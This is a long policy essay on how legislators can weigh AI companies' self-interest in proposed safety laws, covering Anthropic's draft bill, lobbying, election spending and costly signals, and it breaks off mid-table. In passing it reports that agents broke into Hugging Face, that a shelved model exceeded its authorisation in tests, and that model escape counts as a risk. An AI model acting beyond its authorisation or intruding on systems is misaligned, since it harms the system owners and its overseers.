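Suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 1.6 and makes only the specialist responsible for reaching it. The generalist can stop its own safety work because the specialist must do whatever is necessary. The generalist collects half the revenue, 3.2, and spends nothing. The specialist does all the work and is left with 0.64, which is still better than leaving the market. The rule has reduced the product's safety from 2 to 1.6.

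| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Generalist must reach 1.2 and specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

The last row shows the other main result of Laufer and colleagues. When the regulator sets suitable minimum levels for both companies, safety rises and both can make more money. Each company was willing to do more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the law makes that possible.

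The harmful effect of the weak rule may depend on the economic model's assumptions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells to several competing companies, and finds that a minimum safety level increases investment in safety whether it applies to the provider or to its customers. Tsoy attributes the different result partly to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, and partly to their leaving out competition among the customers. His model covers everyday failures such as bad advice, not catastrophic risks. He still found that the provider may invest too little in safety, because its customers keep part of the benefit. Both models give a legislator reason to place some of the duty on the general-purpose developer, and to be suspicious when a developer asks her to regulate only the users.

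### Open-weight and Chinese competitors

A rule can also hurt a competitor by making its business model illegal or impractical. Closed labs compete with open-weight models, which customers can modify and run on their own machines, often for less than a closed lab charges. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, published by Tom's Hardware, cites a Mozilla estimate from September that open-weight models were a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Many come from Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI reportedly supports an effort in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips.

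Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" to ask for a slowdown just as cheaper Chinese models were taking business from American labs. She also thinks the labs are worried about safety. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the safety views are sincere but doesn't want the companies to form "a safety cartel".

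Open-weight models carry a danger that closed ones don't, because anyone can remove the training that makes them refuse harmful requests and then publish the altered version. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, said that this makes a model more likely to answer but not more capable. Defenders of the altered versions say they help security researchers. Flick considers that plausible but thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because nobody can control who uses a public model.

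Legislators therefore need to find the clauses that an open-weight developer could not obey. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, the proposals on which it later based its draft bill. One option in it would let an agency order a developer, in extreme cases, to restrict access to a model already in use. Anthropic can do that by changing settings on its own servers, but a company that has published a model's parameters cannot get the copies back. A legislator could keep the power for closed models and require more testing before anyone publishes an open one, since the developer has no control after publication.

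The framework also recommends official channels for reporting "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of an expensive one. These channels would help keep dangerous capabilities from spreading and would also protect the labs' revenue.

A Townhall article names Meta, which has published open models, as the competitor most exposed to this kind of regulation, and objects that audits are fixed costs. But it also reports that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so an audit fee would not hurt Meta, and only a clause that conflicts with publishing models could.

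Chinese competition makes the companies' interests less simple than Loke's remark suggests. An American law that slowed Anthropic but not a developer in Hangzhou would help the Chinese company. American labs would gain most from a package that combined safety rules at home with limits on Chinese chips or models. If a company asks for both, legislators should judge the limits on China separately, not accept them in order to get the safety rules.

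### Whom Anthropic's draft bill covers

Anthropic has not released its draft federal bill, so public details come from Politico's 16 October report and later summaries. Covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers, report major incidents to the Department of Commerce and submit to regular reviews by registered outside evaluators.

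These duties fall on Anthropic, so the draft does not follow the pattern that Laufer and colleagues warned about. But several would cost Anthropic little because California's SB 53, which Anthropic (2025) endorsed, already requires large developers to disclose how they handle risk and to protect whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly before it passed, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A federal version of the same duties would mostly raise costs for companies outside California's reach. The outside evaluations and the government's power to block a model are more likely to impose new costs on Anthropic.

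Sacks said in October 2025 that Anthropic's campaign for state laws was "damaging the startup ecosystem". In a post that appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". Whether the draft would have evaluators police such competitors depends on a definition.

Under the revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's June framework, a startup with $100 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending owes nothing, however large its models are. A well-funded new lab with no revenue would be covered once it spent more than $1 billion on research, but the illustrative $20 million would then be less than 2 per cent of its research budget. It seems unlikely that either company would close because of the law, so the claim about startups does not hold for direct costs.

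It does much better if the draft relies on computing power alone, which is the version Sacks attacked. A startup with $100 million in revenue would then spend 20 per cent of its revenue on compliance. Crossing the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is not especially expensive. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at a realistic rate of use, so the training run would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The startup could spend more each year on compliance than it had spent on the training run that brought it under the law, and more companies would be in that position as chips became cheaper.

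Published accounts leave some doubt about which version is in the bill. Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals, but the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), attributes the revenue and spending tests to the framework and does not say the bill repeats them. A legislator with the text can check the definitions. If the tests are missing, she can add them, and Anthropic would find it awkward to oppose its own wording from June. Adding them would also meet Sacks's condition that the rules apply only to true frontier companies.

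Anthropic also did not invent the revenue threshold for its own bill. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use $500 million, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports the same figure in a House discussion draft. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has argued that simple rules with such thresholds could benefit the whole industry.

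But Frazier adds that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. Costs could reach them indirectly, since Baker Botts expects the testing and reporting duties to shape contracts between AI developers and the businesses that use their models. An exempt startup might still have to answer a large customer's long questionnaire. Legislators could ask exempt companies what SB 53 has cost them, and the answers would be better evidence than either side's prediction.

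### When the government could stop a model

Other critics think that the draft is too weak, especially where it would restrain Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if several conditions held:

- The model poses a foreseeable and imminent danger on a large scale, meaning damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt.
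- The risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
- The Department of Commerce asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and the judge agrees.

No other department, agency or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that a model likely to kill only a few people would escape regulation, as would one that enabled fraud. This is slightly overstated, because developers would still have to test and report on such a model, but the government could not block it. Under the draft, the government could act before 50 deaths occurred if it showed that they were imminent. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by the leading labs has caused damage on that scale. The July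 breach at Hugging Face might not have met the standard either.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* observes that the draft's figures resemble those in California's SB 53. SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophes that a developer must plan for and report on. High figures are reasonable for that purpose because they keep companies from writing reports about trivial risks. But the draft uses them to limit when the government can act.

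The imminence requirement also works poorly with the court order requirement. A lawsuit may take too long to prevent a harm that is a few days away, and if there is time for a lawsuit, Anthropic's lawyers can argue that the harm is not imminent.

A legislator who wants a stronger clause can choose from three versions that Anthropic itself has proposed. Its framework lists court enforcement as one of several options, and suggests that in an emergency an agency could impose a temporary restriction that lapses unless a court upholds it. Under another option, an agency could act against a developer that had skipped a required evaluation or denied its evaluator enough time or access, which officials could prove without predicting a catastrophe. The blocking power that Amodei proposed in November goes further. According to Hot Air's summary, the test is whether a risk is unacceptable, and the government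 would have to follow a defined administrative process.

The ban on action by other agencies clearly stems from an order the Commerce Department gave Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Using export controls, the department told the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, reportedly with as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 after nineteen days. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticizes the government for acting in secret under unpublished criteria, and calls for Congress to create a proper process.

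Anthropic would gain a great deal from a law that made such an order impossible. Other developers and their customers would gain too, since any of them could be next. But the order came from Commerce, the one department that would keep its power under the draft, so the ban on other agencies would not protect Anthropic from another one. The requirement for a judge's approval would, but only if it also applies to export controls. The ban would stop, say, an energy or health regulator from suspending a model that endangered the systems it oversees. Congress could require fair procedure and quick judicial review for every agency's orders without taking away the agencies' powers.

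The draft raises a similar problem by letting labs pay the evaluators who review them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. An evaluator would still have an incentive to go easy on the lab, because it would want to be hired again. The June framework had suggested having companies pay into a common fund and having an agency assign evaluators at random. Either measure would weaken that incentive.

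Some evidence suggests that Anthropic objects to strong enforcement in particular. According to unnamed sources in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close*, the three senators were close to proposing their own bill when disagreements with the company delayed it. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose risks publicly, which would burden it little, but objected to giving the Commerce Department a lasting power to seek injunctions, which could take its product off the market. After the events of June, though, even a company with no interest in weak regulation might have been wary of that department.

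Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House. That bill would make a model's escape from control a reportable incident even if it harmed no one. However, an analysis titled *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* criticizes the bill for letting the government act only on large events, so the worst weakness in Anthropic's draft also appears in a bill Anthropic did not write.

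Critics who say the bill crushes startups and critics who say it barely restrains Anthropic can both be right. If a law applied to anyone above 10²⁵ FLOPs but let the government block only models that threatened a billion dollars in damage, it would impose paperwork on many companies and block almost none of their models. A legislator could fix these problems separately, by narrowing the coverage and lowering the harm threshold.

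### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

Philip Morris, which made Marlboro and sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, spent years supporting a law to regulate cigarettes. That law, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco products. Philip Morris's main competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, and opponents nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

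They had a point. Restrictions on advertising make it harder for a small brand to win smokers from the market leader. New products need the FDA's permission, while those already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market without it. Congress also barred the FDA from banning cigarettes outright or reducing their nicotine to zero. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied the company's internal documents in "Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco" (2005) and concluded that the company also hoped regulation would make it look legitimate after years of lawsuits.

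Other clauses cost Philip Morris money. The law funds the FDA's tobacco work through fees based on market share, so the largest company pays the most. It also banned words such as "light" and "mild", which had helped sell cigarettes that were no safer than others.

Meanwhile, smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. In 2006 a federal judge found that Philip Morris and other companies had deceived the public about the danger for decades. Philip Morris's position on the bill was no guide to how deadly cigarettes were, since they had been just as deadly when it fought regulation. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and the American Cancer Society knew what the company stood to gain and supported the bill anyway.

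Philip Morris's gains showed which clauses needed more work. For example, Congress could have made it easier to introduce less harmful products, so that the review did not favor old cigarettes over new alternatives. If Congress had rejected the whole bill because Philip Morris liked it, the FDA would still have had no authority over cigarettes, and Philip Morris would have gone on selling them.

The same reasoning applies to each clause of an AI bill. If a legislator can remove the company's gain and keep the protection, she should amend the clause. For example, she could add a revenue test to a threshold based on computing power. Sometimes she can't separate the two, as with a safety test, which always favors the company whose models pass it. Then she has to decide whether the protection is worth the advantage it gives the company. She should delete a clause only when it benefits the company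 and protects nobody.

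## Checking a company's words against its lobbying and its sacrifices

Amending a clause deals with what a company would gain from it, but the company may not support its own proposal once legislators start writing it into law. In November Sacks accused Amodei's lobbyists of pushing for something other than what Amodei had written, and much of that accusation can be checked.

A legislator can start with the company's positions on actual bills, since a speech in favor of "regulation" commits it to nothing. She can then ask for every letter and amendment the company sent, and compare them with the bill's text before and after. Lobbying spending is harder to interpret, because American disclosures give the sums and the subjects but usually not which side the lobbyist took. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, while Anthropic reported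 $720,000 and Meta more than $24 million. Finally, she can look at what the company has given up without any law requiring it to.

The date of an endorsement also matters, because a company risks very little by endorsing a bill after the governor has agreed to sign it. A company can sincerely want regulation and still oppose a particular bill it thinks is bad, but then it should be able to offer other wording that would achieve the same purpose.

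### Altman's licence and the EU AI Act

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw the licence from a company that broke its safety standards, and independent auditors would check compliance.

The European Union was already considering an AI bill. In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high-risk" merely because someone might use them in a risky way. *Time* obtained the paper and published it in June 2023. The high-risk label would have brought duties on documentation, data and human oversight. OpenAI wanted those duties to fall on the companies that put its models to risky uses, the kind of rule Laufer and colleagues warned about. Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman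 told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law. He withdrew the remark within two days.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. It sets separate rules for them, and developers of the most powerful models must evaluate their safety and report serious incidents. OpenAI got the change it asked for, but Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, so nobody can say how much OpenAI influenced the outcome.

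The paper came eight months before the hearing, so Altman could have changed his mind in between. His London remark is harder to reconcile with the testimony. OpenAI gave up nothing in 2023 by asking for an agency that no one had designed, whereas the European bill was close to becoming law. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* noted that by the autumn of 2026 Altman was advocating a "lighter touch regulatory stance" in an interview with Politico. The column criticizes AI companies for welcoming only regulation they have designed.

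### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency and to bar the state from penalising a company for poor precautions before any disaster had happened. In August legislators largely did both, though the attorney general could still ask a court to halt a dangerous activity. They also changed developers' duty from "reasonable assurance" to the more familiar "reasonable care". Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but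 that Anthropic was not certain of this.

OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener, sent the same day that Amodei wrote to Newsom, it argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. OpenAI had endorsed federal bills that summer, but these would have given the government's AI safety institute a legal basis and paid for research and education. None would have created the licence Altman had asked for. Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

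Anthropic's record here is better than OpenAI's, because it named the clauses it disliked and moved towards support when legislators changed them. But the most important change it won made the bill weaker. The request is defensible, since a regulator who punishes companies for inadequate plans may punish honest disagreement about what is adequate. Anthropic reportedly showed the same preference in 2026, when it objected to giving the Commerce Department lasting power to seek injunctions.

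### From SB 53 to Illinois

Wiener's next bill, the disclosure law SB 53, was less strict, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or a testing agreement with the federal government. Legislators granted a small part of this request by letting the state accept federal standards in place of its own for incident reports. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI praised it for opening a path to agreement with federal rules. Meta called the law a positive step. That summer, Meta had set up a California political committee to back candidates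 who favored light regulation of AI. It had also refused in July to sign the EU code, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to sign.

New York's RAISE Act changed more than SB 53 did. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic's Jack Clark criticised it at the time as too broad and said its fines could hurt small companies. Assembly member Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, disputed that. After months of lobbying by the industry, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the new version.

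In Illinois in 2026, OpenAI backed and Anthropic opposed SB 3444, a bill to shield developers from liability for certain catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Both companies reportedly supported another bill, SB 315, which combined disclosure duties like California's with outside audits. The audit clause is especially worth tracking across versions of SB 315, because California dropped its own. Companies' positions are easier to check in Illinois than in most states, because organisations can register there as supporters or opponents of a bill on public forms called witness slips.

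Over these four years, OpenAI was usually slower than Anthropic to support state safety bills, and became more favorable to California's and New York's once they required little beyond disclosure. Anthropic backed disclosure earlier and more firmly. Neither company fought in the states for a power to stop a model before it did harm, though Altman had asked Congress for one in 2023 and Amodei did so in 2026. Sacks therefore has a point about the gap between essays and lobbying, but his charge of regulatory capture is weakened by the fact that much of the lobbying made the rules lighter.

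### What policy experts saw

Seventeen interviews from early 2024 suggest that this is a common pattern. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, leaving out anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. They asked which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture and how companies were trying to bring them about. These were the channels of influence that the experts named most often:

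| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research and researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Relying on executives' prestige and technical reputation | 7 |
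| Media capture | Influencing officials through the press | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that the industry would end up with weak rules or none. Some also mentioned self-serving rules. A former congressional staff member said that a large company might want to write its existing practices into law, so that its competitors would have to catch up while it spent nothing more. That fairly describes what a company could gain from SB 53. But only three interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars.

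Wei and colleagues also reported that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, citing *Time*'s account of OpenAI in Brussels among other sources. They cautioned against declaring AI policy already captured, and most of their interviewees thought it was not.

The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much influence companies exert through it. The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues found some of the experts through people they knew. Four experts called donations an important channel in early 2024, before either of the large AI election networks existed, so a new round of interviews would probably produce a higher number.

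A company's safety work can also be a way to influence regulation, as Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in "Anti-Regulatory AI" (2025). The title is their name for protective technology that also shapes how governments regulate. They describe two ways a company can use it. The company can adopt a technique such as synthetic data, which imitates real people's records, to keep its activities outside the reach of an existing privacy law. Or it can promote its own safety evaluations until regulators adopt voluntary standards that the industry controls.

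Yew and Judge show what safety work can be used for, but not why a company did it. The same evaluation might catch a dangerous fault and provide a talking point against a law. A legislator can check whether the company offers its practice as a reason to have no legal duty or asks for the same duty to bind everyone. OpenAI did the first when it asked California to accept a voluntary code in place of state rules. Amodei did the second when he proposed embedded evaluators for every frontier company. The voluntary accord of 29 September is closer to OpenAI's request. AI researcher Gary Marcus summed up the accord's first point as "We agree not to be regulated". The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors but, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out, left out government oversight.

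### Election spending

By the November 2026 midterm elections, people on both sides of the debate over AI regulation were spending on campaigns, mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic.

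Their totals depend on what one counts. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports CNBC's tally of federal filings up to 20 October. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives broader figures from after the election, though its figure for Public First comes from the group itself.

| Spending counted | Leading the Future | Public First and other pro-safeguard groups | Source |
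|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional primaries | about $26 million | $32.1 million | UA.News |
| Congressional general elections, to 20 October | about $8 million | $6.9 million | UA.News |
| The midterms as a whole | at least $54 million | more than $63 million (Public First alone) | NDTV Profit |

Stan reported that a tracker run by the writer Molly White put the two sides' combined spending on House and Senate races at $79 million. The broader totals are higher partly because they include state races, such as Florida's election for governor, on which Leading the Future spent more than $2 million.

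The largest fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First's side spent about $15 million for him. Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, beat him by 39 per cent to 35.

That race complicates any judgment of OpenAI. The company had welcomed the final RAISE Act six months earlier, and its president, Greg Brockman, was now one of the biggest donors to a network trying to defeat the law's author. Brockman gave as an individual, and many OpenAI employees objected so strongly that he dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. The memo he signed with Altman in November does not strictly contradict his donations, because it contained no offer to support binding law.

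Anthropic's donations match its public position more closely. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that Amodei had given Public First $1 million himself, and that Anthropic had given millions to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition may have little effect, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and ask other donors to fund campaigns. The donations show that Anthropic wants regulation enough to spend money supporting it, but a company that expected to profit from regulation would do the same.

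Win rates are a poor guide to what the money achieved. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races.

The advertisements also don't explain what the donors want. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", and another that promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". McAdams was among the candidates who received the most support from Leading the Future, yet after winning he called for federal guardrails on AI. Byron Donalds, whom the network had backed for governor of Florida, supported state regulation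 that its funders oppose.

### When a sacrifice is evidence

A company might lobby and donate out of sincerity or self-interest. Its sacrifices might help show which. The economist Michael Spence explained the logic in "Job Market Signaling" (1973), using the example of employers who cannot see how able an applicant is. They can learn something from a degree even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that less able people find it so hard to earn that they don't try. Similarly, an act can show sincerity if an insincere actor would not find it worthwhile. Such an act is called a costly signal.

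Applied to a company that delays a model, the logic needs three quantities. C is what the delay costs in lost sales and lost ground. R is what the company gets back whatever its motives, such as goodwill, a higher share price or a better chance of passing a law it likes. V is the value that a careful company places on the added safety for its own sake. A careful company delays if R + V is greater than C. A cynical one, for which V is zero, delays only if R is greater than C. The delay therefore distinguishes between them only when

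R < C < R + V

In a hypothetical case, a delay costs a company $400 million and brings in $200 million of goodwill. A careful company that values the added safety at $500 million would come out $300 million ahead, while a cynical one that places no value on it would lose $200 million, so only the careful company delays. If the goodwill were worth $600 million, both would delay, and the delay wouldn't help an observer tell them apart. Judging a company by its sacrifice therefore requires asking what it received in exchange, as well as how much the sacrifice cost.

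Outsiders also have to be able to see the sacrifice, because a company can easily claim to have given something up when it hasn't.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks and would delay it further if necessary. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. This 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone.

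Amodei argued that a six-week delay is a lot when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead. METR, which Anthropic had invited to review its internal data and interview staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If so, six weeks now is worth about twelve weeks of last year's progress.

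Anthropic kept working during those weeks, though. It could still improve and sell the models it had already trained, and use the idle chips to serve customers. The delay affects a product that would not have gone on sale for some time anyway.

Reassigning staff is a more convincing sacrifice. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment, which aims to make models behave as people intend. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, made the same point, objecting that the title mentioned only the pause. Few people can do this work, and their time is lost to the next model whatever happens to the schedule.

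Commercial interest alone might also explain the delay. One purpose of the delay was to protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. Anthropic is building new computing systems for this, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Theft would endanger the public if the model was dangerous, but Anthropic would also lose its most valuable property. Another possible explanation is that the new systems were not ready in November.

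Investors may like a slower pace for their own reasons. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested in September that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. A newly listed company would clearly benefit from a respectable reason to spend more slowly.

The share price can't settle the matter. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay. At a market value of around $1.3 trillion, that rise was worth close to $200 billion, far more than a six-week delay could plausibly cost. If the essay had caused even a small part of the rise, R would exceed C and the delay would prove nothing. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post very critical of Anthropic, points out that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which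 forced some funds to buy them, and nobody can separate the effect of that buying from the effect of the essay.

**Who can verify it.** Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. According to the same post, Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in the prospectus for its listing, where a postponement of "more than a month" appeared among the risks to investors. This makes the delay more believable, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can be sued. It also means Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a drawback a month before Amodei presented it to the public as a good example.

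Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and one with an employee's access could audit the schedule, although the blogger says no one ever could. The evaluator could look up the planned date, see when the training run starts and count the people who changed jobs. The public lacks a published statement from such a person, which Anthropic could arrange at almost no expense. The 14-day wait would be harder to check, because Anthropic exempts safety work and decides for itself which research counts as safety.

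The postponement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is sincere, and the staff moves are somewhat better evidence. An older case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became a household name, while Claude did not appear until the following March. Anthropic may have lost an enormous market by waiting, but a sacrifice reveals a company's motives only to the extent that the company expected the loss, and hardly anyone knew in the summer of 2022 that the market existed.

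Amodei described a later case in an October 2026 post on X, quoted by Tech Trenches. He wrote that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By then the company knew very well what a lead was worth. Four months is also much longer than six weeks, and customers could see that they couldn't buy the model, though they couldn't see the reason.

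### OpenAI's shelved release

At the end of September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

This was a more immediate loss for OpenAI than giving up a training run, because it had already paid to develop the model and was weeks away from selling it. GPT-6 Astra remained on the market, so OpenAI lost only the extra revenue from an upgrade and any customers who went to a competitor in the meantime. It has not published a figure for the loss. Altman and Brockman's remark about a "real competitive cost" referred to the September pause in training and evaluation, not to this decision.

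The goodwill OpenAI earned was probably worth less than Anthropic's. The news came from a newspaper report rather than an essay by the chief executive, and it made OpenAI's newest model look unreliable. When R is low, even a moderate sacrifice could distinguish a careful company from a cynical one.

But even a cynical company would have had a strong self-interested reason to hold the model back. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. A second such incident, this time with a product that OpenAI knew exceeded its instructions, would have invited lawsuits and angered customers. Carmakers recall cars with faulty brakes whether or not they care about their drivers. In the formula, the true cost of shelving the model was the lost sales minus the damage OpenAI expected to suffer from releasing it, which could have been negative.

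Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, so OpenAI could not have faked holding one back. But it could have given a false reason, for instance if the model was not good enough, and the company holds the test results. Government testers or outside evaluators could check the reason if OpenAI let them run the same tests on the same model.

Even if the decision reveals little about OpenAI's motives, it is some evidence of danger. If OpenAI withheld a nearly finished product because releasing it would have been bad for business, the company believed the fault was real, despite strong commercial reasons to hope otherwise. Employees' doubts are evidence for a similar reason. VandeHei and Allen recount an Axios report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Many of these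 employees own shares or options that would lose value if the companies acted on those views.

Legislators can propose a sacrifice themselves instead of waiting for a company to choose one. Anthropic has twice resisted giving officials more power to act before a disaster, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now says that regulators should be able to block a training run. A member of Congress could put that power into a bill and ask Anthropic to endorse the exact wording before the committee votes. If Anthropic refused, Amodei would lose some credibility. If it agreed, it would be helping to create a power that officials might use against its own models.

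## Deciding whether to bargain and how much to ask

Endorsing such a power would have downsides for Anthropic, so its lobbyists would probably want something in return, perhaps a single set of national rules or protection from orders like the one in June. The legislator would then have to decide whether to bargain and how much to ask for.

A company that stands to profit from a bill will give something up to see it become law. The self-interest that makes critics suspicious is therefore also a reason to bargain. A legislator who turns the company away for being self-interested loses whatever it would have conceded. She could instead make her support conditional on duties that the company would otherwise fight.

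A rule that benefits a company also needs less policing. A lab that has accepted a delay wants its rivals to comply too, and may notice a competitor's violation before officials do. The lab could still gain by cheating in secret, so the government would need inspectors, but the industry would not be united against them.

### The most a company will accept

The standard analysis of such deals comes from research on pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator who negotiates with a polluter while the legislature considers a law. If the talks fail, the law may or may not pass. The polluter will accept any agreement that costs less than the law would cost it on average:

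Highest acceptable cost of a deal = p × L

Here p, known as the regulatory threat, is the company's estimate of the probability that the law will pass if there is no deal, and L is what the law would cost the company. Their product, pL, is the company's reservation point, the worst terms it would accept before preferring no deal.

Suppose a lab fears a law that would cost it $400 million. If it thinks the law has a 50 per cent chance of passing, it will accept duties that cost up to $200 million. If it thinks the chance is 10 per cent, it will accept only $40 million. To see what a legislator could get for these sums, imagine that the law has three parts, with invented figures for what each costs the lab and what the added safety is worth to the public:

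| Duty | Cost to the lab | Value to the public |
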